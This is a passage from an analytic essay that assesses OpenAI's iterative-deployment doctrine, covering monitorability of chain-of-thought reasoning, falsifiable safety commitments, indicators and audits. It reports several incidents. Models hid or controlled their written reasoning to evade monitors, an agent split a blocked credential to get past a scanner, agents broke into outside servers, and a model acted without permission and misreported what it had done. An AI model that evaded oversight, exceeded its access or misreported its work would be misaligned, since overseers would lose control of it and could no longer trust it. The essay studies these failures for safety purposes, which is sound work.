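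This is a good argument for deployment, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. But deployment helps only if developers can tell what the model is doing. One way is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes et al., 2025) recommends investing in this method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation after the Hugging Face attack, said the work would have been much harder without chain-of-thought transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

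Monitoring a model's written reasoning became less reliable in 2026. In the system card for Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI said that monitorability was substantially lower than in earlier models. In one evaluation, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning made it write less. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only actions.

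OpenAI also tested controllability, which is how often a model can change its written reasoning when instructed to. High controllability is a bad sign, because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could also use that ability to conceal something. In a test with more than 13,000 tasks, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking changed its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

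Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra couldn't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. This comparison is reassuring as long as the monitor was equally good at detecting misbehaviour in both models. If it missed a larger share of Astra's, Astra would have received fewer flags even if it behaved no better than Sol.

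OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. It reports that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, though the researchers call both measures imperfect proxies. Progress that brings new abilities may therefore also hide failures, so the assumptions about jumps and visibility could both be false at once. The earlier calculations of how blame spreads treated assumptions as independent, which looks too generous here.

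GPT-6.2 Astra fits this expectation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. He thinks that "for now" monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape.

However, OpenAI noticed and published this loss of visibility, which might also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which might teach it to fool one. The researchers tested the method on three models whose monitorability had declined, for example through training that compressed their reasoning or taught them to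 evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. Nobody has shown that this works on a model like Astra.

One way to estimate v comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose OpenAI's team finds 30 serious faults in a model, an outside team working separately finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

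30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together the teams found 38 different faults, so visibility (v) is about 76% and roughly 12 faults remain undiscovered. This estimate of v is too high if some faults are hard for everyone to find, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, because both teams would then miss the same faults. OpenAI should therefore treat 76% as an upper limit and give one of the teams records of real use.

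### Whether fixes carry over

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. This is its best answer to both Wentworth and Mowshowitz, because it doesn't require every lesson to hold after every change. But the caution can also protect the doctrine from evidence, since OpenAI could count any lesson that carries over as a success for iterative deployment and dismiss any failure as something it had warned about. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to say what proportion of lessons it expects to carry over.

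Monitoring models' reasoning was a safeguard that depended on a weakness a later model largely lacked. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presented this weakness as reassuring for safety and described the research as consistent with iterative deployment. The finding was true of the models OpenAI had tested, but six months later, Astra could control its reasoning in most of the cases quoted above.

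OpenAI deserves credit for continuing to measure controllability after publishing good results on it. Other results carried over better to GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations. However, Mowshowitz suspects that such tests overstate alignment more as models get stronger, in which case similar scores would mean that alignment is getting worse.

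Pachocki is cautious about this too. Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA* summarizes an essay in which he says current methods can produce good behaviour in familiar conditions but don't guarantee that it will extend reliably to new ones. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that he also wrote in the essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

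The share c is probably the easiest of the five to measure. For every fault it corrects in M₁, OpenAI would write two sets of tests and keep one out of all training. It would run this held-out set on M₂ before making any repairs specific to M₂. If M₁ passed 95% of those tests after its repairs and M₂ passes only 60%, many of the fixes haven't carried over. The other set wouldn't be enough, because M₂ may have learned to pass those tests without learning the behavior they are meant to check.

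### Whether release earns the credit

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it found in laboratory testing, without releasing the model to the public. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done.

OpenAI could fairly answer that its testers learned what to look for from earlier models' failures in use. But much of that experience came from its own staff, as with the long-horizon model, so it didn't depend on public release.

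A count of corrected faults also leaves out some effects of release. Mowshowitz rejects OpenAI's "Rorschach test" account partly for this reason. He thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off investment in AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and pushed it toward becoming a product company. These effects depend little on whether progress is continuous. If OpenAI learned a great deal about safety from the release but the release also sped up every competitor, the overall effect on safety could have been negative even with a high d. A defender would reply that the same attention gave governments and researchers an early start, a reason OpenAI gave in 2023 for releasing gradually.

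To estimate d, OpenAI could have a second team keep testing M₁ in a sealed environment for three months after its release, without access to users' reports, and then compare the serious faults the team found with those found in public use. If the public found 40 and the sealed team found 28 of the same faults, release was necessary to find at most 12, or 30%. The experiment would be expensive, and it would somewhat underrate private testing, because a company that relied entirely on private testing would presumably invest more in it. But it would give OpenAI a numerical estimate to use instead of the claim that "it would have been worse without the release".

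### What counts as deployment

The doctrine assumes that people agree on when a model has been deployed, but OpenAI has used "deployment" in different ways. In 2025 it contrasted real-world testing with laboratory experiments. In July 2026 it credited iterative deployment with catching failures during limited internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, where the company trains and tests models in isolated environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment, where they become more broadly available.

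The choice of definition decides which incidents test the doctrine.

| Incident | Where it happened | If only public release counts | If staff use also counts | If tests and training also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Public use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-horizon model evading restrictions | Staff use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face break-in | Evaluation | No | No | Yes |
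| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authorized scope | Internal testing | No | No | Yes |
| Model reaching the internet on September 20, 2026 | Training run | No | No | Yes |

On the narrow definition, the Hugging Face break-in isn't evidence against the doctrine, and catching the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra isn't evidence for it. The same is true of September 20, when monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. On the broadest definition, all five incidents count as evidence, but a company that trains a model in secret and never releases it is also practising iterative deployment, so the doctrine no longer recommends anything its main rival rejects.

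It would be unfair to switch between definitions by counting internal discoveries as successes of iterative deployment and break-ins as research accidents. OpenAI's three stages would make this easy, since the Hugging Face test falls under research. Altman didn't do this. He called the break-ins part of a learning process, which treats them as something the doctrine has to account for.

OpenAI's own categories suggest a workable rule. Practical use by staff or customers would count as deployment, with separate records for each, and training and evaluation would not. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and thinks developers can responsibly be much more aggressive with the closed kind because they have better options if something goes wrong. Assessing OpenAI's public releases then means comparing the customer record with the staff record, since a more secretive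 company could also have a record of staff use.

Incidents outside the definition can still test individual assumptions. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so under this rule it provides little evidence about what public release achieves. It is still evidence about whether lessons from one setting apply in another, and about visibility, because staff saw warning signs and misjudged them.

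## Whether revisions of the doctrine have made it more testable

OpenAI has revised its case for iterative deployment several times since 2019, including by changing how it uses the word "deployment". The table applies Lakatos's question, whether revisions lead to new predictions that come true, to OpenAI's main texts. OpenAI didn't always say what prompted a change, so the second column gives the most relevant event before it.

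| Date | Event before it | What changed | New prediction | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI trains GPT-2 and fears misuse | OpenAI withholds the full model, then releases it in stages | Misuse gets likelier as generated text becomes more reliable and coherent | Broadly yes, with GPT-3 |
| March 2022 | Almost two years of outside use of GPT-3 | OpenAI looks for many kinds of misuse, not mainly disinformation | Stronger systems will often take longer to evaluate and align | Partly: safety work delayed models in 2026 |
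| February 2023 | ChatGPT's launch | OpenAI argues for a gradual transition and adds the exit clause | None with a date or measure | Nothing to check |
| March 2025 | New models that reason step by step | OpenAI rests the doctrine on continuous progress | AGI will be one point in a series, not a sudden jump | Open: OpenAI hasn't defined a jump |
| April 2026 | None that Altman names | Altman adds society-wide defences and possible periods of waiting | Models' emergent behaviour will get harder to predict | Probably: new failures surprised OpenAI that year |
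| July 2026 | A long-horizon model evades restrictions | OpenAI monitors whole series of actions | Other developers will face similar problems | Yes: Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their models |
| September to November 2026 | Break-ins, Astra's Critical rating, an 11-day halt | OpenAI adopts safety cases, admits outside assessors, publishes perplexity figures and proposes limits | Confidence in monitoring will increasingly hold back progress | Too early, though the first signs fit |

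OpenAI offered none of these predictions as a test of the doctrine. Most are passing remarks with no date or measure, so the last column contains many hedges.

### The GPT-2 dispute

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but released only a version 8% as large. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months.

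In May 2019, OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, in which it would publish progressively larger versions of the model and study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the February stance. OpenAI released a version about a quarter of the full size in May and one about half the full size in August.

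Outside partners studied the models in the meantime. According to OpenAI's report that August, one partner found that 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But when OpenAI released the full version in November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

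In March 2025 OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a single jump. In April 2026 Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, rejected the 2025 account. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He worried more about the new account's effect on later decisions, because it seemed to him to set up a burden of proof under which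 people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and otherwise the company keeps shipping.

The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. In its announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as the reason for the staged release of GPT-2 and didn't mention a sudden jump to AGI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI now gives much the same reasons for iterative deployment.

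OpenAI's account does have some basis. Jack Clark, its policy director in 2019, told MIT Technology Review that people who build AGI will need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. OpenAI was therefore partly using GPT-2 to practice for AGI, but it could do that without expecting AGI to arrive all at once. Brundage's "100%" is also slightly too strong, because OpenAI didn't introduce staged release until May.

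In the version of the disputed passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, while the company's page now has "initially didn't release". The word "initially" implies that the model did come out later, which was part of Brundage's point. It isn't clear why the wordings differ.

### What depends on the GPT-2 case

If OpenAI held GPT-2 back because of a mistaken theory and iterative deployment was the correction, then anyone who wants to delay a release today seems to be repeating the mistake and has to prove the danger first. But if Brundage is right that caution was part of iterative deployment from the start, a harmless outcome is what a successful trial would produce, and the same strategy could justify holding back a much stronger model.

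The harmless outcome doesn't by itself show that the caution was excessive. Suppose that releasing a model at once has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, which a staged release would avert, and that staging costs $2 million. Staging is worth it, because the expected harm is $5 million. But 19 times out of 20, releasing the model at once would have caused no harm, and the caution will look excessive. Altman writes that OpenAI was nervous because it wasn't sure what the impact would be. That uncertainty was real, and learning later that the impact was mild doesn't make it a mistake.

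The ease with which others could copy GPT-2 is better evidence for Altman. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Vanya Cohen, who recreated it as a recent master's graduate, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Other developers had released larger models by November, and OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release to provide a test case. The delay probably gave the public little protection.

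The worry came partly true with GPT-3. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. Some were promoting dubious medical products through spam, which was one of the misuses on the 2019 list. "We were right but early" is one of the excuses that Tetlock's experts used, but it is stronger here because OpenAI had written in November 2019, before GPT-3, that misuse would become more likely as the generated text improved.

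Disinformation campaigns, which OpenAI had feared most, were a smaller problem than it had expected. It had limited the length of GPT-3's outputs to hinder them, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. This is a good example of learning from deployment, because the company dropped a specific assumption after evidence from real use counted against it.

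### The case that the doctrine is degenerating

A critic can point out that OpenAI was much more specific in 2019 than in 2023. In August 2019, OpenAI planned to release the full GPT-2 within a few months, but said that "findings from a partner, or malicious usage of our 774M model, could change this" (the 774M model was the half-size version). Readers knew who was examining what and roughly when OpenAI would decide, whereas the 2023 exit clause included none of these details.

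Later texts left OpenAI more room for discretion. In 2025 OpenAI described revision as a principle built into the Preparedness Framework to keep the framework from "ossifying". In 2026 Altman promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints "with more evidence", but he didn't say how much evidence. He also wrote that models' emergent behaviours will become harder to predict. That may well be true, but it gives OpenAI an excuse for surprises in advance, and it fits badly with a strategy of learning from each system how to make the next one safe. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release very often and change little each time, and that OpenAI hadn't convinced him its systems would differ so little.

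The changes also tend to follow incidents, as in the last two rows of the table. Such a change accommodates a known failure, and under Lakatos's test it does not count as progress until it also predicts something else.

OpenAI can set dated goals. In autumn 2025 it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced on time that it had met the goal by its own metrics, Kahn reports. It also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its three main texts on iterative deployment give no comparable date for a safety result, so the entries for 2023, March 2025 and April 2026 are the critic's best evidence.

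OpenAI's conditions weren't very strict in 2019 either, so the contrast with that year is weaker than it looks. In August 2019 it estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November its own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's output, and OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly to help others study detection.

OpenAI also argued that the full GPT-2 model was only marginally more convincing than the half-size version released before it. Readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version. The gain over the quarter-size version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large. If a company compares each model only with the one before and takes small enough steps, every increase will look marginal.

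Changing course after an incident isn't a fault either. A company that changed nothing after its agents had broken into someone's servers would be worse. The critic's case depends on whether the 2026 changes have consequences that OpenAI didn't already know about.

### The case that it is progressing

Some revisions make the doctrine more testable, such as the addition of long-horizon monitoring. In one incident before that change, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. The new monitor should detect such a plan, and OpenAI could measure how often it does.

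OpenAI gave no catch rate for its replay of earlier failures, which covered only failures the company already knew about. A catch rate on new kinds of evasion would be much better evidence.

People can also check whether OpenAI has a safety case before a training run. IT之家 reports that OpenAI says safety cases slow its releases. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so after any failure it can say that it is still working towards one. The published perplexity figures are more definite, because outsiders can see whether the next model's score continues the trend once OpenAI publishes it.

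The most testable addition came on November 16, 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months there examining four claims, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
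- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learned only from employees, but it may report a refusal.

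These terms partly address a concern from 2021. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they shared unflattering results. OpenAI still chose its own assessors. Mowshowitz thinks it chose well but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's September 12 pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the pledge. Altman had promised in April to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. If the company has dropped the stronger pledge, that promise would seem to require it to explain why.

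A defender can also point to predictions that came true, such as the 2019 remark about misuse. In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, and three months later it rated one High for the first time. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that the ability to rely on models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing", and some of GPT-6.2 Astra's test results in November supported his claim. But his warning doesn't follow from the claim that iterative deployment makes AI safer, and it weakens the assumption that failures become apparent.

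The case for calling the doctrine progressive therefore rests mainly on the first and last rows of the table, and to a lesser extent on 2022. I think the doctrine has become more testable since September 2026. It isn't yet progressive in Lakatos's sense, because most of the new content hasn't been tested.

### The "industry standard"

Altman claimed in OpenAI's anniversary post of December 2025 that iterative deployment has become the industry standard. Even if it has, that doesn't show that it works, since competitors may have copied a bad idea.

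Competitors would have copied iterative deployment whether or not it makes AI safer, because releasing models brings in money, users and investment. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observes that learning from practical experience fits well with OpenAI's commercial strategy. This approach also fits its rivals' strategies, so their adoption of iterative deployment is only weak evidence that it makes AI safer. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it does. If other companies had a 90% chance of adopting a strategy that works and an 80% chance of adopting one that doesn't, their adoption should raise that confidence only to 63%.

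Adoption is better evidence when the adopter gives something up. In 2019 Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged release and held back their largest models, which suggests that they took the argument seriously, although the institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted". Altman, in 2025, was describing the practice of releasing early versions, so the standard he had in mind may not include the caution that these developers copied in 2019.

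Companies can also adopt a practice and fail at it. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A count of companies that adopted staged release would still include Stability AI.

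The outcomes of developers that adopted iterative deployment would be more informative than the number that adopted it. But as adoption spreads, the practice becomes harder to assess because fewer comparable developers remain that release models differently. If the whole industry deploys iteratively and incidents rise, defenders can answer that incidents would have risen faster under another policy.

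### A test made for sciences

OpenAI can make some of its own predictions come true, which makes their success weaker evidence. In early September 2026, according to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. About two weeks later OpenAI halted training of its most capable models. The halt fits his prediction, but his own company decided on it. The first High rating has a similar weakness, since OpenAI both built the model and rated it.

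A company can also make its own predictions false by fixing the problems it predicted. Suppose OpenAI forecasts that its next model will attack systems outside its assignment in a fifth of tests, and then retrains the model until it never does. The forecast would be wrong about the finished model even though the policy worked. A fair evaluation would have to compare the forecast with the model's behaviour before the retraining.

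Scientists try to discover new facts, whereas a safety policy is meant to reduce harm. A hospital can require its staff to wash their hands for decades without making a new prediction, and nobody would call the rule degenerating. Calling OpenAI's recommendation to deploy in steps degenerating is therefore no criticism of it, though the term can apply to the empirical claim behind it.

Lakatos's test can still be useful for that claim, but a successful prediction should count in the doctrine's favour only if OpenAI couldn't have made it true simply by deciding to, and if somebody outside the company can check it. The slowdowns then don't count. The 2019 prediction about misuse counts in part, because the spammers acted on their own, although OpenAI measured the misuse itself. Apollo's four claims count for more, because OpenAI's training affects how its models behave but can't determine what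 Apollo will find in the records.

Pachocki expects new abilities to appear as log-perplexity falls further, and OpenAI can't simply choose which ones. Outsiders could check that prediction only if he named some of these abilities before the models developed them.

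## Making the restated commitments able to fail

A prediction published in advance can still escape refutation if nobody is assigned to check it or if a bad result changes nothing. The restated claims about software patching, loop latency, low stakes and release gates specify indicators, numbers and dates, but most have no outside judge and no fixed consequence for failure.

A commitment that can fail needs eight parts. The table illustrates them with a promise that OpenAI will find at least 90% of serious incidents before anyone outside the company does. (OpenAI could choose another percentage, and the reasoning would stay the same.)

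| Part | In this commitment | What defenders can do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI finds nearly all of its serious incidents first | Retreat to a weaker claim, such as that detection is improving |
| Indicator | Share of serious incidents that staff or monitors find before outsiders do | Pick a flattering measure afterwards, such as the number of alerts |
| Number | At least 90%, with failure at 7 or fewer out of 10 | Call any result high |
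| Time window | The first ten serious incidents that begin in 2027 or later | Say that the share will recover |
| Data source | OpenAI's complete incident log, plus reports from outsiders | Leave out awkward incidents, or never look for them |
| Judge | An outside evaluator who can read the log | Let OpenAI decide which incidents were serious |
| Consequence | No more capable release until the evaluator confirms the repairs | Admit the failure and carry on |
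| Rule for revision | Changes apply only to the next ten incidents | Lower the number once the results look bad |

OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 have an indicator, perplexity, but lack most of the other parts a commitment needs to be able to fail. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site relaying TechCrunch, Pachocki measured perplexity on OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders can't verify the values. InfoCom adds that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the proposals "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

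Downes is a little unfair, because Pachocki did ask for a definite first limit. But no developer can breach that limit until someone sets it.

### Severity

A commitment can have all eight parts and still be almost impossible to fail. If OpenAI promised to be the first to find at least 1% of its serious incidents, we would learn nothing if it kept the promise. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, has developed Popper's idea of a severe test to deal with this problem. Her minimal rule in *Severe Testing* (2019) is that a claim hasn't passed a severe test when people have done little or nothing that would have refuted it if it were false.

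Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, a journal article with the same main title, set two conditions for data to support a claim H:

1. H agrees with the data.
2. If H were false, it very probably would not have passed the test so well.

A smoke alarm's silence is consistent with the claim that there is no fire, but it meets the second condition only if the alarm has a working battery.

For the promise about incidents, we can calculate severity. Let p be the probability that the developer finds a serious incident first, and assume for now that incidents are independent. The probability that it finds exactly k of ten first is

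P(k) = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents from ten. The commitment fails if k is 7 or less. A developer at exactly 90% keeps its promise, but it could still fail through bad luck:

P(fail) = 1 − [P(8) + P(9) + P(10)] = 1 − (0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349) ≈ 0.07

For a developer that finds only half of its incidents first, the same calculation gives

P(fail) = 1 − (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.95

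So the test wrongly fails the first developer about 7% of the time and correctly fails the second about 95% of the time. Failing anyone who found 8 or fewer would be stricter, but a developer at exactly 90% would then fail 26% of the time.

A developer can pass without reaching 90%. One with a true rate of 80% would fail only 32% of the time, so a score of 8 out of 10 is good evidence that the true rate is above 50% but poor evidence that it is as high as 90%. To show 90% at the usual 95% standard, a developer would have to be the first to find 29 incidents out of 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The rule favors the developer when the evidence is unclear, which is reasonable when failing stops a release, but OpenAI couldn't advertise a pass as proof of 90%.

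The test is weaker with fewer incidents. Each rule in the table has less than a 10% chance of wrongly failing a developer at exactly 90%.

| Incidents | Fails if the developer found | Developer at 90% fails wrongly | Developer at 70% caught | Developer at 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or fewer | 3% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 or fewer | 8% | 47% | 81% |
| 10 | 7 or fewer | 7% | 62% | 95% |
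| 30 | 24 or fewer | 7% | 92% | more than 99.9% |

With three incidents, the test has no better than an even chance of catching a developer that misses half. Yet a developer with only three serious incidents may well be doing a good job. The developer could enlarge the sample by counting near misses, or by letting testers plant violations and measuring how many its monitors catch. Testers can plant many violations, but only for faults they have thought of.

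Incidents may also not be independent. If one gap in OpenAI's monitoring lets three break-ins through, those break-ins are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the judge should group incidents that have the same cause.

Choosing the indicator after seeing the results can ruin any of these tests. Suppose a company with bad monitoring tracks five independent indicators, and each has a 30% chance of looking good anyway. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so if the company can choose which one to report, it will very likely pass despite its bad monitoring.

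Mayo makes this kind of objection to Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Some defenders of Bayes factors hold that the severity of a test doesn't affect the strength of the evidence. Mayo replies that a hypothesis built to fit the data then gets as much credit as one stated beforehand. A careful Bayesian can avoid this problem by asking how likely OpenAI was to find something good to report. That is hard to estimate from outside, but OpenAI can make the estimate unnecessary by announcing the indicator in advance.

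She also warns against comparing a claim with only one rival. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it very strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over that claim, but it is hardly evidence that the figure is 90%. OpenAI usually compares gradual release with a single sudden release, which has the same weakness because it leaves out slower schedules.

### Indicators in self-driving cars

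Engineers who build self-driving cars already attach numbers to safety claims. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators along with a safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but a claim can also be false while the measurement stays within the threshold.

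Suppose a carmaker claims that its cars see pedestrians early enough to brake gently. It sets a limit of one unexpected emergency stop per 10,000 kilometres, and the cars make two in that distance. The claim is now false, even if nobody has been hurt. The company has to find the cause, correct the safety case and decide what to do about the cars, such as reducing their speed, keeping them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road.

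This partly solves Duhem's problem, because engineers have agreed beforehand which claim a bad measurement counts against.

The standard requires developers to use leading indicators, such as emergency stops, which give warning before a serious loss, and not only lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes after they happen. OpenAI could track break-ins as a lagging indicator and the share of planted violations that its monitors catch as a leading one. It could add both to the safety cases it now prepares before major training runs. If the catch rate fell below its threshold, the safety case would lose one of its supporting claims and the run would pause.

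Ratiu and colleagues also propose a check on the indicators. If a serious loss occurs while all the lower-level indicators look normal, the set of indicators is inadequate. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal and went unnoticed for up to 54 days. If OpenAI's indicators had looked normal throughout, this check would have required the company to fix the indicators as well as the agent.

They acknowledge that a complex system in a changing environment may fail in ways that no set of indicators covers, and that a response may come too late to prevent a loss. They describe their work as initial. It analyses the reasoning behind the indicators but does not measure whether using them prevents accidents.

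### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, has a simpler rule for stopping releases when a measurement crosses a limit. A team sets a target for its service, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, the amount of failure it will tolerate. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), published by Google, applies this to an example game service. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 may fail. If more fail, the team halts all changes and releases, except the most urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again.

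The halt makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of the outages. Thurgood's policy also has rules for likely disputes. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team has to investigate it and give at least one repair top priority. If errors were wrongly left out of the count, the team must work on reliability. If the count included errors that affected no users, the team may keep developing features. The chief technology officer settles disputes, and the policy has a review date about a year after approval.

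Teams can act before the budget runs out. In an example from Google Cloud, automatic alerts first warn the reliability engineers that the target is at risk, and these engineers call in the developers if they need help. The reliability engineers block releases if the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the cause.

The promise about ten incidents can work in the same way. It allows for two incidents that outsiders find first. A third would break the promise immediately, even if it were only the fourth incident of the year, so nobody would need to wait for the tenth before stopping releases. OpenAI could still repair its existing models and send security fixes to defenders during the halt.

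Error budgets best suit failures that do little harm and happen often enough to measure accurately, such as failed requests in a game. OpenAI should not be allowed a set number of catastrophes, so for those the budget has to apply to leading indicators, such as missed alerts or agents that leave their assigned environment without doing damage.

### Who could judge and enforce

The judge has to be able to see the evidence, and someone, not necessarily the judge, has to be able to act on the verdict. The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI are well placed to judge because they could read internal records and work out who found an incident first, which nobody can do from press releases. But OpenAI chose them, and no published term gives them the power to stop a release. Apollo's team is also staying for only four months, and ten serious incidents might take longer than that, so a judge's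 contract should last until the window closes.

According to Free Press Journal, Altman said in September that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors" and didn't need to wait for legislation before giving the public more confidence. Later that month, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

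The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of each company's board. It therefore provides someone to judge compliance and someone who could enforce that judgment. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor or single testing method. President Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports.

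Under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all violations, and the monitor does, the auditor could correctly report that it is operating as intended. The companies have agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and those meetings would be a good place to agree on what share of violations a monitor must catch.

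The laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026 give auditors a firmer basis than a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. But auditors still need something definite to check. If they check a company only against its own framework, and the framework requires it to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the company can pass without reducing the risk to any particular level. The accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. InfoCom reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier AI on November 30, a few hours before OpenAI published its own proposals.

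OpenAI could also write the commitment into contracts, promising refunds to large customers if the judge found a breach. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains that the company's customer agreements cover availability, and that missing a contractual target may lose it money and damage its reputation. Refunds would give someone outside OpenAI a financial reason to enforce the commitment. They would not help a victim who wasn't a customer, as may have been the case with Services Australia.

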